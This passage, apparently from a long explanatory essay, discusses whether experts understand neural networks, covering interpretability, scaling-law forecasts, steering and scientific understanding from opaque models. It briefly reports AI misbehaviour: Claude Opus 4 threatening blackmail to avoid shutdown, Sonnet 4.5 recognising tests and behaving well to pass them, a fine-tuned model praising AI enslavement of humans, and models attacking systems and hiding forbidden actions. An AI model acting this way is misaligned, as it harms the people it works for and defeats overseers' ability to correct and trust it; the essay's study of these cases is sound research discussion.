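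Her argument also applies less to LLMs than to image classifiers. Hill notes that in some programs that turn words into lists of numbers, taking "king", subtracting "male" and adding "female" gives a result close to "queen". She finds this unsurprising, since the programs reflect the structure of text that people produced. For the same reason, we should expect an LLM to contain many concepts we would recognise, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

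### A hundred lines of code

Another possibility is that experts understand how a network is produced but not the network that results. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They teach this code to students, who come to understand it. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording can inspect any of them, but neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

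They explain the difference by how far each thing can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody has found anything like this for the board game Go. If we count only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 reasonable choices at each, there are

100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰

of them. A fact that rules out half of the games hardly helps. It would take about 18 such facts to single out one game of noughts and crosses, and about 5,300 to single out one of these games of Go. People have written many books of advice on Go, but however many rules we collect, the ones we have left out still matter a great deal.

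Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No principle yields all these facts, so anyone who wants to know them has to learn them from the world. At the time, researchers could not easily shrink a network trained on a large standard collection of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

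The learning rules, by contrast, are short. An engineer who knows them can change the design and build a network for a different task, while someone who has only the finished weights can do little except run the network. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should likewise spend more effort on how brains develop and learn than on the resulting connections.

This supports half of what Guest and colleagues say. The designers understand the part they designed, which is important, but they did not design the weights. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance and start with random ones. A dog breeder is in a similar position. She chooses the parents and knows what she is breeding for, but she can't work out from this how a sheepdog's brain makes it herd.

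Guest's website, *Critical AI*, quotes Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". The remark fits a program in which somebody has written each step. Developers know how to order a neural network to reduce its errors on the training data, but they don't write the steps it follows.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a useful description of a trained network would let us write a good network directly, without training. This test of understanding is so strict that a heart surgeon fails it for the heart, because she couldn't build one. It also applies to whole networks, and parts of a network may be much easier to describe, as the 28 neurons that Llama uses for addition suggest. Gyges worries that a network with no redundancy would have no explanation shorter than itself. Current networks do have redundancy,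 since even GPT-2 contains several sets of connections that can do the same job.

### How far ahead the engine looks

The computer scientist Alon Zakai replies most directly to Guest and colleagues in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level* (2026). He applies David Marr's three levels to a traditional chess engine, whose code people write by hand. Suppose you have bet that you can beat it. You know its goal is to win, and you can inspect any part of the machine, but neither helps much unless you can work out how it picks its moves.

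If you learn that a game-playing program looks only three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four. If it relies entirely on a list of memorised positions, you can play odd moves until you reach a position that isn't on the list, and it will blunder. These facts belong to the algorithmic level, between the goal and the code. We can also measure how far ahead a human player looks.

| Level | Hand-written chess engine | Neural network trained on chess |
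|---|---|---|
| Computational (the problem) | find a move that leads to a win | find a move that leads to a win |
| Algorithmic (the procedure) | for example, look three moves ahead and count the pieces; the programmers chose this | whatever training produced; researchers have to investigate |
| Implementational (the machinery) | program code and a processor | multiplications by known weights, and a processor |

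The designers of the hand-written engine know all three levels because they designed it, but the designers of the network made choices only at the top and the bottom. They gave it games to learn from but didn't specify whether it should memorise positions or calculate, or how far ahead it should look. So Guest and colleagues' list is correct, but it leaves out the level that a person relying on the system would most want to know about. Zakai's other example is an app that estimates the carbohydrates in a meal. Before trusting it, a person with diabetes would want to know whether it uses an expert's database or some rougher method.

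In a passage that Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues accept that we don't understand the data "compressed or stored" inside a network. They think of the network as a kind of database, and when we search a digital library, we are interested in the documents rather than the search software.

Zakai answers that we already know how ordinary search software works, but not how a network uses what it has stored. He imagines a chess database that records positions and who won from each. Its developer then adds a hidden step for positions that aren't in the records. The program tries every move two levels deep and reports a win if all the results lead to a win. A user who gets an answer can't tell whether the program looked it up or worked it out. We can't tell with a chess network either, and no developer can tell us about the hidden step, because no developer wrote it.

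A network is much smaller than its training data, so it has to compress what it stores. One way to compress a chess position is to add up the value of each side's pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook, and ignore their positions on the board. Another network could compress the same games differently and play differently as a result. Even if everything in a network comes from its data, we still have to find out which procedure it uses to compress that data.

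### From one unit to millions

The reply that Guest and colleagues would probably make is that there is no separate middle level to discover. Networks consist of units, and each unit does roughly what logistic regression does, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

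where *w*₁ and *w*₂ say how much each input counts and *b* is a constant. A bank might use it to estimate from a customer's income and debts whether she will repay a loan. Statisticians understand this formula very well. Guest and colleagues ask why understanding one unit should not give us a mechanistic understanding of thousands.

A staircase light shows what changes when units work together. It has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. Let *x* be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and let the unit answer "on" when the sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. To get all four cases right it would need

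*b* < 0 (both down, off)

*w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0 (one up, on)

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 (both up, off)

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is even larger, so it is also positive. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

Three connected units can detect when exactly one of two switches is up. The first turns on when at least one switch is up, the second when both are, and the third when the first is on and the second is off. The share of possible rules that a single unit can follow shrinks as switches are added, from 14 of 16 for two switches to 1,882 of 65,536 for four. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that simple model neurons, once connected, can carry out every logical function.

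Someone who understands one unit can work out with a pencil what these three do. So the inference from one unit to many is correct if "understand" means having everything one needs, in principle, to work out the rest. By that definition, anyone who understood whole numbers and powers also understood Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove. But the rule "exactly one switch is up" isn't in any of the three units. We find it by tracing how they connect, and nobody has done this for most of an LLM's billions of weights.

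The word "mechanistic" doesn't settle the question in favour of Guest and colleagues either. According to Rabiza, who applies the philosophy of mechanisms to AI, a mechanistic explanation of a network identifies the parts that matter to its function, which may be neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activity, and the role each one plays. We can get the parts from the formula for a unit, but not their roles.

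Zakai's other argument comes from physics. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Physicists who treated them as tiny billiard balls knew how two such balls collide, but had to develop statistical mechanics to see what follows for so many at once, such as the law

*PV* = *NkT*

which connects the pressure *P*, the volume *V*, the number of molecules *N* and the temperature *T* through a constant *k*. No single molecule has a temperature or a pressure. Hardly anyone would deny that physicists understood gases better afterwards, although they had learned nothing new about how two balls collide.

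Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains will turn out to be as simple as gases, and their reasons largely apply to trained networks too. Molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of everything since birth. Each weight in a network also has its own value, set by a long training run. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will find a law for an LLM as short as the one for gases. Understanding one unit still doesn't imply understanding many together, because even with a gas, a person can understand the parts and have a lot to learn about the whole.

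Zakai also appeals to what networks can compute. A large enough network with a layer of units between its inputs and its output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like. A model that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back can in principle, with enough time and memory, carry out any procedure a computer can. So we learn as little about a model's procedure from knowing that it is a neural network as from knowing that it is a computer program.

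These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and a particular network may be too small to have them. Zakai admits both points and says nobody knows whether training searches the full range of procedures. The theorems are therefore good evidence that we can't determine a network's procedure from its design, but no evidence that any given network has learned a sophisticated one.

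### Only correlations

This dispute is partly about facts. In another passage Zakai quotes, Guest and colleagues write that networks are "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. If that were true, there would be much less to find at the algorithmic level, and the designers would already know more of what there is to know.

Whether neural networks provide only correlations depends on what counts as a correlation. If any regular relation between inputs and outputs counts, then a pocket calculator also provides only correlations, and we learn nothing from the claim about how a network works. Gyges accepts that an LLM is "just statistics" but finds the phrase misleading, and compares it to saying that rivers are just water, from which we learn almost nothing about a particular river. If the claim is that networks only record which things tend to occur together in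 their data, then the evidence is against it. The network that learned to add by rotating angles got nearly all new sums right. Beckmann and Queloz add that when networks make this sudden change from memorising to generalising, known as "grokking", they typically become simpler inside, as if they had replaced a pile of stored examples with a rule. We would not expect this from a system that only collects more associations. But grokking has been clearest in small networks, and we can't tell from it how much of a large LLM works this way.

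The rest of the dispute is about usage. Both sides agree that developers know the training goal and the arithmetic, and that they can't predict everything a model will do. Guest and colleagues call that knowledge understanding. Zakai says scientists also use the word in a way that includes knowing the procedure in the middle, but he doesn't say that Guest and colleagues use it wrongly. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, so each new fact about the procedure adds to it. On his usage, a developer who knows only what she designed understands her model somewhat, and an interpretability researcher who has traced one of its circuits understands it a little better.

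### Who gains from mystery

Guest and colleagues think that talk of mystery helps to sell AI, and others suspect the same. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read emails saying that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. The model threatened to blackmail him in 84% of the runs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that even the heads of the largest AI companies agree that LLMs are black boxes. Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* (2025) objected to press coverage that combined the blackmail story with the black box claim, because it encouraged readers to imagine a hidden moral struggle. The testers had written a scenario in which the model's only options were blackmail or shutdown, and the model produced text that fit the scenario.

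Yet Salvaggio also says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was right when he wrote that his company doesn't understand how its own models work, since nobody can yet explain how training formed the links inside them. Salvaggio resents that this real gap distracts from things companies know and could publish but keep secret, such as which data they trained on and what hidden instructions they give a model.

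Companies can also profit from claiming to *understand* AI. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. The firm was arguing against safety advocates who had cited the problem. Researchers who study the insides of models at leading AI companies publicly denied that it had been resolved. Since people can profit from either claim, we learn little about which is true by asking who profits.

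The other worry is about the argument that neural networks may be conscious because we don't understand them, just as we don't understand how brains produce consciousness. Zakai agrees that this is a bad argument, but he faults the inference from "we don't know how it works" to "it may be conscious", not the premise. People in 1950 didn't know how aspirin worked, but that was no reason to think it might be conscious.

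Zakai adds a qualification in a footnote. He takes the philosopher Daniel Dennett to hold that consciousness depends entirely on how a system processes information. If that is right, someone who doesn't know a model's procedures can't rule out that it is conscious. Zakai isn't persuaded by Dennett, but even on Dennett's view, not knowing a model's procedures gives us no reason to think the model is conscious.

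## How much of a trained model researchers can explain, predict and control

Many of the people who know neural networks best say they don't understand them. Introducing its interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, Anthropic says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In 2024 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called it accurate to say that we don't understand how neural networks work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked out how a tiny network adds, "strongly seconded" this, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also answer no to the title question of their *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*

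Researchers who say that nobody understands trained models don't all mean the same thing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei means that nobody can say precisely why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another, or why it makes a mistake it usually avoids. He also worries about prediction, because developers who can't see a model's mechanisms can't rule out that it will deceive them.

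Yudkowsky and Soares compare LLMs with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted, with some confidence, how changing one would affect the program's behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of this for LLMs, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure.

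A network might fail the Deep Blue test even if people understood it completely. Each neuron usually contributes to many features, so most single numbers inside a model have no meaning of their own. Some connections may also serve no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study useless or harmful connections between recognisable features, which they think arise because the features have to share a limited number of dimensions. A full account of the model would describe these connections as accidents. So it is fairer to ask whether experts know what the features and circuits do than whether they can explain every number.

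### Grown rather than built

Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions of training, which shape a model roughly but don't determine its exact structure. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares such models to a tomato plant, which people can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

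Engineers normally understand a machine because they chose each part for a reason. Deep Blue's builders, for example, wouldn't have included a part without knowing what it did. Nobody chose the weights of an LLM one by one, so its developers don't come to understand it just by making it. This shows only that understanding a model takes further work. People can learn a great deal about things they didn't build, as botanists have about tomato plants.

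Researchers can study a network more completely than a botanist can study a plant, because they can read every weight, record every internal state and repeat an experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a strange science, because networks are mathematical objects that people made and can inspect in full, yet researchers have to study them by experiment, as if they were natural phenomena.

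Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is doubtful given how long chemists sold aspirin without knowing how it relieved pain. AI is more unusual for what it can do than for how poorly people understand it. A contributor to the discussion of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups trained networks with cultivated plants and most drugs, as artefacts whose behaviour people can't readily explain, unlike planes, bridges and the Linux operating system.

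Even the parts of a model that people design come partly from trial and error. One example is SwiGLU, a small component now used in many LLMs. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* recounts that the paper introducing SwiGLU did not explain why it helped and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

### Opaque to whom

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of the steps that matter. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. For example, someone who has read Feucht and colleagues' account of how Llama adds months knows steps that an engineer who helped build Llama may not.

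How much of a trained model people can understand depends largely on which steps they need to follow. Anyone with the weights and enough patience can follow the multiplications, but most of the procedure those multiplications carry out is opaque even to the model's developers.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell classified opacity by its causes. A company may keep a system secret, a person may lack the technical training to follow it, or the system may be too large and too unlike human reasoning for anyone to follow. Publishing the training data and hidden instructions would remove some of the secrecy, and a programming course would help with the lack of training, but neither would explain how the model distinguishes a cat from a dog. The philosopher Kathleen Creel instead classified opacity by what someone can't see, which may be the overall algorithm, the way the code carries it out, or what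 happened on a particular run. The developers of an LLM mainly lack knowledge of the overall algorithm.

Humphreys also described a stronger condition, in which a person *could not* know all the relevant steps because of the kind of being she is. An LLM's arithmetic meets this condition. Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it generates, so a person checking one per second would need about 250 years to check one token.

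We don't yet know whether the algorithms that networks learn are also too hard for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They think their field can't succeed unless this is true, which is a reason to hope for it but not evidence.

### Explaining an answer

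The method that Anthropic's researchers used to trace Claude's diagnosis of preeclampsia is one of the most developed ways to explain a single output. When they published it in 2025, they reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The prompts were short, and each took a person hours to analyse. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, and even in the successful cases they had captured only part of what the model did.

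The researchers substituted networks of features for the original model, but even the largest, on its own, chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Error terms correct for the difference on a given prompt, so a path through the diagram can end at an error term, which explains nothing further. The method also can't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another, because it takes as given which words the model draws on at each point.

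Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a long list of features, and it is hard to say how much error in this rewriting would be acceptable. Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on them. Researchers found designs with a smaller error, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team admits that it is unclear what a better score means. An error of zero would be ideal, but nobody expects one, and nobody knows how to convert any other value into a measure of how much of the model people understand.

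A second difficulty is that, even with no error, several explanations may fit equally well, just as several circuits in GPT-2 could do the same task. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on simple logical rules and searched through all the candidate explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several ways to interpret a single circuit. More than one procedure could also pass the usual tests, in which researchers alter internal states and watch the result.

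Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has just one ideal explanation. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one that also goes through the same internal stages. The stricter kind requires

**s***ᵢ* ≈ **x***ᵢ* for every layer *i*

where **s***ᵢ* is the internal state that the explanation predicts at layer *i* and **x***ᵢ* is the state that the network is actually in.

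Looking inside two networks can reveal differences even when they behave identically. In the last section, the network for the staircase light had one unit for "at least one switch is up" and another for "both are up". A different network could have one unit for "only the top switch is up" and another for "only the bottom switch is up", and turn the lamp on when either is active. Both networks turn the lamp on for the same switch positions. But when both switches are up, the first network's two inner units are on and the second's are off.

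We still have some freedom in how we describe the units. When the unit for "at least one switch is up" is off, we can equally well read it as a signal that neither is up, and say that the lamp is on unless neither or both switches are up. No experiment could distinguish these two descriptions, and the choice between them matters no more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rival explanations matter when they predict different results for some change nobody has tried.

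Changing a model to see what happens can also mislead researchers. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have switched off one part of a model and seen other parts take over its work. Models also sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that look arbitrary, so an explanation of how a model handles one prompt may not apply to a similar one.

### Three per cent of what?

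In an interview that SubEasy's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* transcribes, Amodei said that we now understand maybe 3% of how the models work. He then went straight on to talk about features. In his essay he writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would give

30 million / 1 billion = 3%

Amodei doesn't say he reached his figure this way, and since he said "maybe", it was probably an impression. But this is the most natural reading that produces the number, and on this reading the number would mean little. It would be the share of features that researchers have found, out of a total of a billion that is also a guess. The researchers used an AI system to identify what those features stand for, and the share would not include how the features work together.

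The value of knowing a given share also depends on which parts it covers. A person who knows 3% of the words in a Finnish dictionary can follow much of an ordinary conversation if those words are the most common ones, but almost nothing if they are the rarest. Similarly, in Llama, 0.2% of the neurons in one part of a layer do most of the computation for addition.

| Figure | Who gave it | Percentage of what |
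|---|---|---|
| about 25% | Anthropic's tracing team | short prompts for which tracing gave some satisfying insight |
| about 3% | Amodei, in SubEasy's transcript | not stated; perhaps features found |
| 0.02% to 2% | Yudkowsky and Soares | the progress needed to deal with the big problems in AI |
| under 0.1% | Yudkowsky and Soares | the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had |

Amodei's 3% and the 2% at the top of Yudkowsky and Soares's range are guesses about different quantities, so their closeness doesn't show that they agree. The Algorithmic Bridge repeats the 3% as evidence that experts "know nothing". Someone else could cite the 25%, the only one of these figures that comes from anything like a count, as evidence that experts are making good progress.

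### Predicting a model before it exists

If experts understood a model well, they could predict how it would behave. They can predict one quantity, the *loss*, before the model has been trained. An LLM predicts the next token by giving a probability to every possible token. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the error for that token is −ln *p*, which is zero when the model gave that token a probability of 1. The loss is the average error over a long text, and *perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss.

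In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as networks grow. With enough data and computing power,

loss ∝ *N*^−0.076

where *N* is roughly the number of weights. Doubling *N* therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. OpenAI later forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and the forecast was accurate.

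The same OpenAI report describes an ability that did not follow its trend. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if the person lost. Earlier models had done worse on the test as they got larger, which suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

The gap between loss and ability has since become much more striking. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses on private computer code since GPT-3.5. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. We can turn these into the typical probability that a model gave to the right next token:

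e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37

e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47

Knowing in 2022 that this probability would rise from 37% to 47% would not have let anyone predict that the models would solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one reason abilities seem to appear suddenly is that steady progress on each token can produce a sharp rise in success on the whole task. Suppose an answer counts only if 20 tokens in a row are right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of success is *p*²⁰, which rises from 1% when *p* is 0.8 to 12% at 0.9 and 82% at 0.99. Such an ability is predictable if somebody knows beforehand how many steps the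 task takes and measures success on each, which nobody does for an unsolved mathematical problem.

Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, on text, but points out that loss doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

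In his figures, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), so ranking the two by loss would put the less capable model first (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Kaplan adds that developers can shift the loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

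Open models show the same pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their general capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

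Developers can forecast a model's overall performance without knowing which specific abilities it will have, much as a life insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Forecasting overall performance takes knowledge, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

### Changing what a model does

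Researchers can change a model's behaviour while it is running by *steering* it, which means adding or subtracting a direction in its internal state:

**x**′ = **x** − *a***v**

Here **x** is the state, **v** is the direction that stands for some concept, and *a* is the strength of the change. The version of Claude that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was an early demonstration. A more useful one came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first found no bad behaviour. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues consider this only a partial fix.

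Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller success. Many models used to answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a version of Llama-3.1-8B and found strong activity in parts associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

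Steering doesn't always work in new situations. Nanda and colleagues found that a classifier built from a model's features generally did no better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data, although they had expected it to.

Training changes behaviour more permanently, and developers use it to give a model character traits such as honesty. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effects of training can also spread further than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. To their surprise, the model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code about a fifth of the time, and some of these answers praised the enslavement of humans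 by AI.

People can control many things they don't understand. Gyges gives the example of drivers who don't know how an engine works, and AI companies have similarly told Axios that nobody needs to understand a technology fully to tame or trust it. But drivers know what will happen when they turn the wheel, while developers know what they have rewarded a model for and often learn what else they have changed only from tests or customers. Amodei points out that some industries can't use a system whose errors nobody can bound, and that the law requires an explanation for mortgage decisions.

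### Full or useful understanding

In December 2025, Nanda's DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a goal that still felt far out of reach. It now tries to pick problems that bear directly on safety, and checks its progress on tasks with measurable results. The team credits the field's useful results so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he can't see researchers ever understanding enough of a model to give the strong guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin describes the most ambitious version of the project as "probably dead" in his introduction to an interview with Nanda.

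Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. According to Lindsey, its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. The team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what a model writes. Another is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was computing when it did so.

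Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a tool suited to such questions, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. For example, an investigator could use it to see that a model was representing the concept of a test, without knowing how the model came to do so. A few of their colleagues still pursue the older aim of reading a network as we read a computer program. Turner and colleagues are working toward this with a single-layer model.

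Some people see the change as a surrender. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody could have explained in advance how Newton's or Darwin's theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from small, practical steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that when researchers have to beat a score, the work that survives is whatever improved the score, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model better.

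Whether the new standard is lower or better depends on what people want the understanding for. To find out whether Sonnet 4.5's perfect test result could be trusted, Anthropic needed to know about one direction in the model's internal state, and a complete map of everything else would have added little. Partial understanding is enough for questions like this. But to guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone, researchers would have to know that they had missed no mechanism for deception. A partial account can't establish that, so the new standard offers less than the old one to anyone who wants the guarantee.

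Amodei's goal falls between these. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed, by 2027, to look inside models and "reliably detect most model problems". Checking that a method finds most problems requires an independent count of them. Anthropic had something like this in an experiment where one team planted a hidden flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers have no such answer to check against when they study a model that nobody has tampered with.

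## Whether scientists gain understanding from models they cannot follow

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from neural networks they can't follow, as long as good evidence connects the network to the thing they are studying. A dermatologist who uses a network to spot skin cancer wants to understand the cancer, and the network is only her instrument. She can use it without following how it works, just as biologists saw bacteria through microscopes about two centuries before Ernst Abbe worked out, in 1873, what limits the detail a microscope can show.

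### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan starts with a model simple enough to run by hand. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He used two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and left some squares empty. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three match it (37.5%) and moves if only two do (25%). After several rounds, no coin has to move, and the coins have separated into blocks of the same kind.

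To learn from this model, we need to know the rule about neighbours, but not which programming language someone used to run it or where any particular coin went. If we knew only that a mixed board goes in and a separated one comes out, we could learn nothing about preferences from the model. So Sullivan accepts that we learn very little from a complete black box.

Even someone who knows the rule has learned only that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Showing that they did so in a real city requires evidence about why its residents moved. Researchers didn't produce any until many years after Schelling's work, and it was limited. With that evidence, the model explained more, although nobody had learned anything new about how it worked. Sullivan calls the earlier problem *link uncertainty*, "a lack of scientific and empirical evidence" for the link between a model and its target.

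### Moles and faces

She then compares two image classifiers that were about equally opaque. The first, from 2017, separated pictures of melanomas from pictures of healthy moles, and its makers reported that it did this better than dermatologists. The second, from 2018, predicted sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women, compared with 50% for guessing.

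Sullivan thinks the mole classifier can give doctors understanding. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, and they rely largely on appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. When the classifier flags a mole, a doctor can use this background knowledge to explain to the patient why she should have a biopsy. If the classifier picks up a new visual pattern, researchers have a good reason to investigate it. Its makers trained it mainly on white skin, so whatever doctors learn from it applies only to some patients.

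The makers of the face classifier hoped it would support a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation and also affect facial features. But the classifier relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which prenatal hormones don't explain. Other research also counted against the theory. The classifier's high score shows that something in the photographs correlates with sexual orientation, but it doesn't show that face shape does or explain the correlation. Sullivan adds that the same opaque network could have helped to explain sexual orientation if other evidence had supported the link.

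The comparison shows that evidence matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is irrelevant. Showing that would require two models backed by equally good evidence, only one of which people could follow. In the mole example, doctors know that melanomas look different from healthy moles, but this doesn't establish that a particular classifier relies on the mole's appearance. It could rely on something else in the picture, just as GPT-2 could sort film reviews by the actors' names. Sullivan answers that researchers can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Such a map can reveal, for example, that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

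Under this answer, scientists still need to know something about what happens inside the model. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes a later technique for auditing melanoma classifiers. It combines generative AI with human expertise to identify which medically relevant factors the classifiers use and where they go wrong. Such an audit would be unnecessary if the evidence about moles were enough by itself.

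A third network, Deep Patient, falls between the other two. Its makers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and used it to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. They suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test is little help in predicting who will get the disease. The network seemed to be tracking doctors' decisions as well as illness. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict these conditions from records and suggests hypotheses to test, but doesn't yet explain why people fall ill.

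### Helping with an explanation or supplying one

Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that whether networks provide understanding depends on what "provide" means. It can mean that scientists use the network to find out something about the world, which happens often. It can also mean that the network supplies an essential part of an explanation, as a theory does, which is much harder.

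To test the stronger meaning, Beisbart describes a "simple setting". Suppose a scientist trains a network on past weather without putting much meteorology into it. She runs it once, and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. For her to understand *why* the storm happened, Beisbart requires that

1. there is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out what is irrelevant;
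2. the explanation is correct, at least in its central respects;
3. she accepts it;
4. she can work with it, for instance to infer what would have happened in slightly different conditions;
5. she is justified in accepting it.

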